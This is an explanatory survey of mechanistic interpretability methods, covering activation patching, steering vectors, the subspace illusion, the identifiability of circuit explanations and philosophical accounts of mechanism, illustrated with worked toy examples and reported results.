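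Shih and colleagues first adapted this method to the quaternion task. The vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, compared with 80% for their own edit. But it was about twice as large as that edit, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions they had edited. This doesn't prove that the vector worked only by pushing the model toward that output, because later layers might have turned it into the same value as the edit, or the model might also have stored the state somewhere else.

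They then asked whether steering recreates the activation that the model has when it performs a task normally. They used two settings, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 new prompts for each. As a reference, they ran the model on shuffled prompts and replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every layer after it. This made the model prefer the right answer on every prompt. They scored the other interventions as

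relative effect = average gain in the right answer's lead ÷ average gain with the reference patch

where the lead is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a fixed alternative.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation at all remaining layers (reference) | 100% | 100% |
| Correct-prompt activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
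| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural change scaled up to the function vector's size | 61% | −10% |
| Another task's function vector, same size | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, same size | 18% | −32% |

At their usual strength, the function vectors were much larger than the typical difference between the model's activations on the correct and shuffled prompts at the steered layer: 77 times as large in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Adding either that difference or a function vector of the same size had little effect. Steering worked in these settings, but not by restoring the layer's normal activation.

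In Llama, the translation vector had a clear positive effect and the control directions did not, so the vector's direction mattered. In Qwen, one of the controls, the other task's vector, did at least as well as the past-tense vector, which suggests that large changes along several structured directions can have much the same effect.

The researchers ran two further tests, on more tasks, to see what the model did with the vector. In the first, they added the vector and subtracted it a few layers later, and its task-specific effect disappeared. Much of the effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, so they found no sign that the model had quickly turned it into a task state of its own. In the second, they assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. The unsteered models usually followed the swap, but the effect of steering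 did not, so the vector wasn't an abstract signal for "the correct answer".

These results come from one task and one layer in each model, which the researchers selected because steering worked well there. They also changed only the last token, but the model might normally represent the task at other tokens or across several layers. The failure of the one-layer patch is also less surprising because the researchers built the vectors from the outputs of attention heads in later layers than the one where they added them. The natural activation at that layer could not yet contain those outputs.

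### Activations the model never normally has

Patching can create an unnatural activation even when every patched value comes from a natural one. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a layer has two activations, and their natural values all lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both of which are on the circle, gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at a distance of 1.41 from the centre.

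This happens because the natural values of the two coordinates depend on each other. When one is close to 1, the other has to be close to 0, and patching one coordinate at a time doesn't preserve this relationship. Grant and colleagues prove that patching can avoid the problem for every pair of inputs only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values is also natural. If the natural values form a solid shape without dents, that shape must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

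They also measured the problem in language models with the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to match another set. They compared altered activations with natural ones, using the distance between two sets of natural activations as a baseline. They tried adding an average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and using distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS is an interchange intervention on part of an activation that learns which directions to copy between runs so that the output matches a proposed algorithm. All three methods moved activations further than the baseline.

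This alone does not invalidate the methods. Many claims still hold if the change doesn't affect the rest of the network. For example, if later layers respond only to whether a value is positive, replacing 2 with 5 may create a combination that never occurs naturally but won't alter the output. A change that doesn't alter the final output may still affect a step in between, so whether it matters also depends on the claim.

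An altered activation is harmful when it produces the expected answer by switching on part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Each of its three units outputs zero if its weighted inputs sum to less than zero, and the circuit assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units' outputs is positive. Each class has two natural inputs. The researchers steered the class B inputs by adding the average difference between the classes.

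| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering moves both B inputs into class A, but the first is classified as A only because of unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural inputs. The first B input's activation is (0, 0, 1, 0), and adding the average difference of (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The fourth number is never negative in a natural activation. Unit 3 computes the first two numbers minus the last two, so it now receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. A researcher who checked only the class would conclude that steering had turned a B into an ordinary A.

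Such a change can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, a separate context value can lead to a third class, C. When that value is 0.9, the steered first B input is classified as C, although no natural input would be. At 0.5 it would look like a normal A, so testing only at 0.5 would miss the difference.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty called the Counterfactual Latent loss to DAS. It pulls each patched activation towards natural activations that have the values the patch is supposed to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In an artificial task, training with only a version of this loss reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in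 both cases. The directions it found also transferred better to classes left out of training.

The penalty reduces harmless differences as well as harmful ones, and smaller differences don't guarantee that every unused pathway stays inactive. An average of natural activations can also be a bad target. In the circuit above, the two A activations average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units output 0 for this average, so the circuit would not put it in class A.

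### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described an "interpretability illusion", in which patching seems to find a feature that the model doesn't normally use in that place. The illusion arises when researchers patch along a combination of two directions, one that carries information the network doesn't use and one that could affect the output but normally stays constant.

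Their example is a network that copies its input, x, to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third normally carries the input to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the researcher patches from a run with input 5.

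| Patch | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ only | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction h₁ + h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch changes the sum of h₁ and h₂ from 1 to 5 but keeps their difference at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. This activates h₂ for the first time, which adds 4 to the output. Patching h₃ gives the same output, even though the network never normally passes its input through h₂. Copying the full values of h₁ and h₂ doesn't change the output, because h₂ is zero in both runs.

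Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, where some heads signal which name comes first and Name Mover Heads use this signal to copy the right one. They used DAS to find a direction for name order in the layer 8 MLP, between these two groups of heads. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that MLP. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues found another direction in the residual stream after the same layer. Each patch's score is the share of the right name's lead over the other name that it removed, so 100% means the two names came out level on average.

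| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the direction had a large effect, although patching the whole activation slightly helped the model. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Those weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so they map at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. The researchers could find an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which makes it hard to argue that training had put the feature there.

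The residual stream direction passed both comparisons. The last token's residual stream is also a bottleneck, so information that earlier layers have gathered there can't bypass the patch. Later components together read the whole residual stream, so for this direction "ignored" means ignored by the three main Name Mover Heads.

The illusion may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had shown little sign of them. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to changing an activation along one direction. Such an edit could switch on an unused route through an MLP that doesn't store the fact. When they approximated ROME edits this way and removed the ignored part of the direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

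### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for the illusion can reject a direction that everyone agrees is correct. In the copying network, that direction is h₃, or (0, 0, 1). Part of h₃ lies in the null space of the output weights, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so h₃ seems to fail the test.

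The calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line on which it lies, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. Rescaling removes the problem here, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the problem worse. The rescaled remainder points along (0, 2, 1), the only direction that affects the output, so patching along it gives 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because its remainder lies on the same line. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than h₃ does. The test therefore can't identify the correct direction in this small network with or without rescaling, though the network's output is a single number, unlike a real MLP's.

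Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They argue that an intervention that activates an unused pathway reveals something about how the network represents information. Activations naturally vary in ways that the next layer partly ignores, and nothing requires this variation to match what that layer uses. Makelov and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that the labels are artificial in the copying network, where a change of coordinates would make the illusory direction look like the correct one. In GPT-2, however, the same change would mix the activations of separate components.

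The reply's third objection is that the evidence is weak. The MLP direction made the model give the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the correct name's lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

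Both sides describe the same mechanism, whatever we call it. The effect of the direction in the MLP is misleading evidence of how the unmodified model uses name order, because copying the MLP's entire natural activation doesn't reproduce the effect.

### When part of an activation does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a general explanation of why patching a learned direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. If researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching all of them. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction.

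This happens in the copying network. Patching the sum of h₁ and h₂ raises the output by 4. Patching their difference gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = −2, which lowers the output by 4. Patching both units leaves the output unchanged because the two effects cancel.

DAS often uses a training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to select directions whose effects the rest of the activation would normally offset. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, its median score is two to three times that of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that DAS tried to match the effect of replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess just before the output. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation, which involves no training.

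By that comparison, the effect of even the more successful direction in GPT-2 looks slightly inflated, since it removed 140.7% of the lead while the whole residual stream removed 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues calculated another direction from what the Name Mover Heads respond to, and it removed 111.5%. They had not trained this direction to have a large effect, so it may be a better guide to the model's normal computation.

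### Checks on a successful intervention

The size of an intervention is the easiest thing to check. If steering works only at many times the size of the natural change, as in the two function vector experiments, it probably isn't restoring the model's usual activation. But a natural size doesn't show that the model is computing normally. In the copying network, the illusory patch moves the activations by 2.8, about half the distance of 5.7 between the two natural runs. Comparing it with a patch of the whole component, h₁ and h₂, shows that it is illusory.

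Matched controls should include both random directions and structured ones, such as a vector for another task. In Qwen, using only a random direction as the control would have made the past-tense vector look much more specific than it was.

The best way to distinguish a written value from a push is to predict what the model will do when the next operation changes. A correct prediction still doesn't show that the model normally writes the value in that place. The illusory patch in GPT-2 works by sending a name-order signal to the Name Mover Heads, which can use it as they normally would. The copying network would also pass the test if a later layer doubled its output, because that layer would double the patched 5 to 10 as usual. Researchers therefore need the operation test to find out whether later layers use a value, and the comparison with the whole component to find out whether the model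 normally writes the value there.

Operation tests are harder outside artificial tasks because nobody knows the update rule, but asking the model related questions can serve a similar purpose. If an edit makes a model treat the Eiffel Tower as if it were in Rome, the model should also change its answers about which country the tower is in and what language people speak around it. Makelov and colleagues cite studies in which editing one fact often failed to change others that follow from it.

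## Can rival explanations pass the same intervention tests?

Two rival explanations can both pass all the checks described so far. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where they call an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation of the same behaviour meets the same standards.

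Suppose two incompatible explanations seem equally likely, and both predict that a certain patch will change a model's answer to "Rome". If the answer changes as predicted, the result counts against explanations that predicted something else, but these two are still equally likely. In the addition network, a better choice of source was enough to distinguish between such a pair, but some rival explanations give the same prediction for every intervention in the test.

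### Listing every explanation of a small network

To find out how common such rivals are, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A full explanation has to include the simpler logic gates the network combines to get XOR and the neurons that compute them.

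They searched in two ways, which correspond to two common ways of working in interpretability:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that computed XOR without errors. For each one, they then listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations.
- **Algorithm first.** They started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate gates, keeping only matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

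The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The second search tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect placements, including some for each formula. Two explanations count as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and most of these explanations are incompatible with one another. The 159 placements are the stronger evidence about intervention tests, because the first search checked its readings only against activations.

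### One neuron, two gates

A second XOR network of the same size shows how this can happen. One of its circuits has 24 valid readings. Two of them disagree about a pair of neurons, P and Q, in the first hidden layer. In one reading, P computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and Q computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. The other reading swaps these two functions.

Both readings fit because P's activation falls into three ranges but a logic gate has only two values, so the researcher has to choose where to divide the ranges.

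| Network's inputs | P's activation | P's value if the cut-off is −0.003 | P's value if the cut-off is 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting gate | | NAND | NOR |

Q follows the same pattern, with cut-offs of 0.230 for NAND and 0.693 for NOR. In both readings, a neuron in the next layer is 0 when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, and 1 otherwise. The output neuron then reverses this value. NAND is 1 and NOR is 0 only when the inputs differ, so both readings give the right answer on every input.

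This dispute may come from the choice of vocabulary. P's activation falls as the number of 1s rises, and a researcher who could describe it that way would not have to choose between NAND and NOR. Other disagreements are harder to resolve. In a third reading of the same circuit, the output neuron ignores the second-layer neuron that the first two readings rely on and copies the other one. The activations alone don't show which reading is right, but intervening on those two neurons might.

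Méloux and colleagues also ran the algorithm-first search on this network, using all 56 formulas for XOR up to a fixed depth. Four formulas passed every interchange intervention, in twelve placements in total. Two are "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "not (both or neither)". These use the same neurons with the labels reversed, so they barely count as rivals. But the first formula alone has two perfect placements, which put the OR gate in different neurons.

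### Larger networks and harder tasks

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

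By contrast, networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decrease levelled off after four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may also have fewer rival explanations. Nobody can list every explanation of a model that size, but Méloux and colleagues trained a network larger than the ones they used for gates to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that their networks are toys, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

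### Matching any network to any algorithm

A neuron-by-neuron search also misses explanations in which a variable is spread over many neurons. Researchers usually handle these by converting the activations to new coordinates, swapping some of them between runs, and converting back. DAS uses a rotation, but causal abstraction allows any reversible conversion, called an alignment map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom can make the test meaningless. If the map can be as complex as the researcher likes, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

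1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite, as with texts.
2. Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

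Sutter and colleagues argue that these are reasonable for language models. They prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random initial weights, if rounding is ignored, and acknowledge that the third can fail when a model has a very large vocabulary.

The proof turns the map into a lookup table. In the addition network, each input has its own activation at a given site, so the map can replace that activation with a code for the whole input and repeat the code in every coordinate. Suppose (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123) and (4, 5, 1) becomes (451, 451). Patching the first coordinate of (451, 451) into (123, 123) gives (451, 123). No input produces this combination, so the researcher can choose which activation it turns back into.

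If the researcher believes that the site holds the sum of the first two digits, the patched output should be 12, so the map sends (451, 123) to an activation that makes the network output 12. A colleague who believes that the site holds the sum of the last two digits can build another map that sends the same code to one that makes the network output 7. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Both researchers can do this for every pair of inputs and score 100%. This works because the patched code identifies both inputs, so the map can do the calculation that the network was supposed to do. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

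A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity on Pythia, a family of language models, using the indirect-object task. They tested an algorithm that checks whether the two names are repeated in the same order or reversed, then chooses the correct name. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learnt the task. Yet the complex maps reached perfect accuracy even on untrained models of every size, with random weights.

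The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every step tested. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. The theorem assumes that the network can perform the task, so the results for untrained models go beyond what it covers.

The maps didn't always succeed. In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items had the same relation, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One proposed algorithm, which began by copying the first item, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their complex map was too small, because the network seemed to retain information about the first item.

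### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can't hold such a lookup table. The restriction is justified if models represent variables linearly, but researchers disagree about whether they do. Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence of non-linear representations, including a finding that models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites the same research as evidence of linear features with more than one dimension, and states that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly. A circle lies in a plane, which a linear map can pick out, even though no single direction in the plane captures the day.

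A linear search may miss a variable that the model doesn't represent linearly. If researchers allow nonlinear searches, they need some way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, which can also memorise answers if they are complex enough, and never agreed on a solution.

Linear maps can also pass the test for the wrong reasons. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a model that correctly writes "the man is" and "the men are". The neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

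Suppose the gender neuron is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches the sum of the two from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man, leaving their difference unchanged.

| Activation | Gender | Number | Sum | Difference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One man | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | is |
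| One woman | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | is |
| One man, with the sum patched from one woman | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | are |

The patch makes the verb plural, as if the subject's gender determined its number. This resembles the subspace illusion, except that the model normally uses the number direction, and only the link between gender and number is false. Copying both values from the sentence about the woman would leave the verb as "is", so comparing the patch with a whole-activation patch would expose the problem in this case.

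Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They report that DAS, using a restricted class of linear maps, found parasite features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Restricting DAS to linear maps is sensible, but high accuracy with a linear map doesn't show that the model uses the proposed variable.

### Testing on new inputs

Another remedy is to train the map on some inputs and test it on others, since a lookup table has no entries for inputs its maker never considered. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a different set, accuracy fell sharply.

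But all their headline results, including the perfect scores on untrained models, also came from held-out test sentences. Those sentences were new but reused the same names. How much a held-out test proves therefore depends on what the researcher holds out. The best choice is cases that the proposed algorithm should handle but a memorised pattern should not. For example, an algorithm based on the order of names should work for any names, so the test could use new ones.

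It also helps to fit the same kind of map to a model with random weights. If the map scores as well there as on the trained model, its score can't be evidence of anything the model learnt. The complex maps failed this control on the indirect-object task. Linear maps did better. Their accuracy roughly followed the model's improvement during training, although it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

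Testing on new inputs may be less useful for detecting parasite features. In the example above, the false link between gender and number would work equally well for any man and woman whose activations had the same values.

### Accepting more than one explanation

Perhaps researchers should stop expecting a single correct explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Explanations can also differ in their level of detail without contradicting each other. "This layer holds the total" and "an earlier layer holds the sum of the first two numbers" could both be true of one network.

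Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, but they designed their experiments to exclude such harmless differences by comparing explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. Some of these explanations might still be two descriptions of one fact, as when one is given in terms of P's activation and another in terms of the number of 1s, which that activation tracks. This reply is less convincing when the output depends on a neuron under one explanation but not under another.

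Whether the disagreement matters also depends on what a researcher is claiming. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable. A researcher who only wants to predict the effects of those interventions can accept either explanation, but one who wants to monitor a particular variable needs to know where it is. Researchers who accept several explanations also need a way to rank them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticises the strict definition of causal abstraction for being all or nothing, which makes partly correct explanations hard to compare.

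### Three kinds of causal evidence

Even if several explanations pass the same tests, the evidence may still justify a more modest claim. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to identify that claim. The ladder rises from correlation to intervention to counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

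Their main example is a chat model that refuses some requests.

| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | A probe can detect refusal at this layer | Whether the model uses these activations to refuse |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
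| Counterfactual | On a prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have led to refusal on that run | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

Correlation is weak evidence because the activations and the refusal may have a common cause. For instance, an earlier layer might respond to alarming words and affect both. Changing the activations directly can rule this out.

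The step from intervention to counterfactual is less obvious. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 harmful prompts, and 60 after an intervention. The intervention might have added 40 refusals and left the original 20 alone. Or it might have made the model refuse 60 prompts it used to answer and answer the 20 it used to refuse. The average effect is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show what would have happened on any particular prompt.

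Unlike a medical patient, a neural network can be rerun on the same prompt with the change applied. Joshi and colleagues argue that to answer a counterfactual question this way, the researcher still has to specify what else stays fixed. If ablating a Name Mover Head causes backup heads to take over, the answer to "What would the model have done without this head?" depends on whether the backups may respond. Joshi and colleagues consider it an open question when patching gives a true counterfactual in a transformer.

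They also use a looser definition of identifiability, which doesn't require that only one explanation survive. The evidence may leave a group of explanations that no available test can separate, and a claim is identifiable if it is true of every explanation in the group. Researchers need new kinds of test to narrow the group further.

In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Typically, a paper would describe a patching result as finding "the circuit" for a behaviour. The figure depends on how strongly readers interpret verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

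### One refusal direction or several?

A sound intervention can lead researchers to too strong a conclusion. In 2024, for example, Arditi and colleagues described refusal as mediated by a single direction. Their experiments gave good evidence that this direction affected refusal, but could not rule out that other directions did too.

In 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues reported that several directions can mediate refusal. This does not contradict the earlier intervention result, but it undermines the claim that there is only one such direction. Wang and Veitch had found the same problem with edits to attention heads.

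The different directions may belong to the same mechanism. Joshi and colleagues note that a concept may occupy a multidimensional subspace, in which case probes trained on different datasets can find different directions within it. Each direction would then capture only part of the same representation. Alternatively, the model might have separate mechanisms for refusal. Researchers could only distinguish these possibilities by testing how the directions interact, for example whether changing one also changes the effect of another.

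### Why it matters when the method already works

Interpretability methods have produced useful results without proof that the explanations behind them were unique, so a developer whose steering direction works reliably might reasonably ask why uniqueness matters. Joshi and colleagues agree that useful results can be enough for exploratory work, but they object that success on the tested prompts doesn't show when a method will stop working. They cite edits that fail when a question is rephrased, and probes and steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

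Suppose a researcher finds a direction for sentiment using positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews. The direction might represent sentiment, topic or a mixture of both. In all three cases, it would separate new reviews of the same two kinds, so a high score on them can't show which explanation is right. A negative film review would help distinguish between the explanations, because a direction that represents topic would classify it as positive.

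A researcher who asked whether sentiment is identifiable from these data would find the problem before the method failed. Sentiment and topic always change together, so nothing in the data can separate them. The researcher would know which assumption to check, what kind of failure to expect, and that collecting negative film reviews and positive restaurant reviews would fix it. Testing on a wide range of reviews might reveal the same failure without any theory, but only if someone thought to include those two kinds.

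A proof of identifiability holds only if its assumptions are true, and these can be hard to verify in a large model. Not every task needs a unique explanation, either. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only identifying the right subspace, whichever directions the researcher uses to describe it, whereas editing a particular piece of knowledge requires separating it from everything else in that subspace.

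## Is the ability to change a model's behaviour a kind of understanding?

A developer who can reliably steer a model must know something about it, even if several explanations of its behaviour remain possible. How much they know depends on what counts as understanding, and philosophers of science disagree about how much of understanding is the ability to produce an effect.

### Knowing what would have happened otherwise

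In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that an explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. "The kettle is boiling because I switched it on" explains the boiling because it implies that the water would be cold if nobody had. Some explanations let us answer more of these questions than others, so understanding can come in degrees.

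In the small model from earlier, which computes 2a − 3b, setting b to 0 raised the output from 0 to 3 on the first input. Several researchers might know how to do this but differ in how much they know about why it works. The table shows what they would predict for the second input, where a is 1, b is 2 and the output is normally −4.

| What the researcher knows | Prediction if b is set to 0 | Prediction if a is set to 3 |
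|---|---|---|
| Setting b to 0 adds 3 to the output | −1 | None |
| Each unit of b lowers the output by 3 | 2 | None |
| The output is 2a − 3b | 2 | 0 |
| Actual output | 2 | 0 |

All of them can make the model output 3 on the first input, but only someone who knows the formula can predict both results on the second. People can therefore have the same control over a tested case but understand the model to very different degrees.

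Woodward's account also allows people to understand things they can't change. Astronomers know that there would be a solar eclipse every month if the Moon's orbit were not tilted, although nobody can change the orbit. Similarly, a researcher might understand how a network spreads a computation over hundreds of components but have no practical way to steer it.

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking argued that scientists have their best reason to believe that something they can't see exists when they can use it to produce effects. If physicists can spray electrons onto a metal ball to change its charge, electrons are real. By similar reasoning, a refusal direction is real if adding it makes a model refuse.

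But Hacking had in mind things whose causal properties scientists know well enough to design new instruments around them. Researchers often find a steering direction by searching for whatever produces the effect. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction this way in an MLP even after replacing its weights with random ones. So an effective direction shows that the network can respond to it, but not that training gave the direction a role.

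### Which parts belong to a mechanism?

Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) applies Woodward's idea to mechanisms. On his mutual manipulability account, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if scientists can change the behaviour by changing the part, and change the part by changing the behaviour. For example, a roundworm backs away when something touches its head. A touch neuron belongs to the mechanism for this behaviour if removing the neuron stops the worm from backing away, and if making the worm back away with a tap makes the neuron fire.

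In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), Baumgartner and Gebharter objected that the second half of this test is impossible. Woodward requires an intervention on one thing to affect another only through the first, because otherwise the researcher can't tell whether the change in the first was responsible. But nothing can change a whole without changing at least one of its parts.

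Their example is the mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when touched. The movement consists of potassium leaving certain cells, pressure in the cells dropping, and the tissue collapsing. Touching the plant causes both the movement and the release of potassium, rather than causing the release through the movement. The same is true of anything else that makes the plant move, so no experiment can change the parts only by changing the whole. Taken literally, Craver's account then implies that no mechanism has any components.

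Most philosophers who work on mechanisms reject the solution that wholes and their parts cause each other, because a whole contains its parts and changes at the same time as they do. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead argue that if whatever changes the whole also changes its parts by a separate route, the best explanation may be that the parts make up the whole.

The objection also applies to language models. When a researcher makes a model refuse by giving it a harmful prompt, and finds that some direction becomes active, the prompt has caused both the refusal and the activation, so the researcher has not changed the activation by changing the refusal.

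In a 2021 reply, *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich accept that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way and argue that scientists never do. Someone who taps a worm's head intervenes on the conditions that start the process. The tap makes the neuron fire, and the firing helps to make the worm reverse. Their revised account combines several experiments to show that the part lies causally between the input and the output. Each of these experiments has a counterpart in work on language models.

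| Experiment | In the worm | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Block the part | Remove the neuron, tap the head and see whether the worm reverses | Ablate a component, give the prompt and see whether the behaviour survives |
| Stimulate the part | Make the neuron fire without a tap | Add a direction on a prompt that would not normally produce the behaviour |
| Start the process normally | Tap the head and record both the neuron and the movement | Give the prompt and record both the activation and the answer |

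Craver and colleagues add that the artificial stimulus and the normal one must have matching results. Brushing a worm's head with a hair makes the touch neuron fire faster, and stimulating that neuron too strongly can kill it. Both are causal relations, but brushing never makes the neuron fire fast enough to kill it. An artificial stimulus is therefore evidence about the normal process only if it produces the same kind of activity, in an overlapping range.

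The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested fail this condition, because they worked only when much larger than the natural change. The models did respond to the vectors, but we learn little from this about what they do without steering.

Craver and colleagues present a matched set of experiments as sufficient but not necessary evidence that a component belongs to a process. If every component had to pass, the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 would be ruled out, because self-repair meant that removing them hardly affected the model's answers. Even a complete set of results shows only that a component belongs to the process, not what it contributes.

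### Breaking a processor one transistor at a time

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a device that engineers already understood completely. They used an exact simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors that ran the Apple I and early Atari games. They studied three of those games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's "behaviours".

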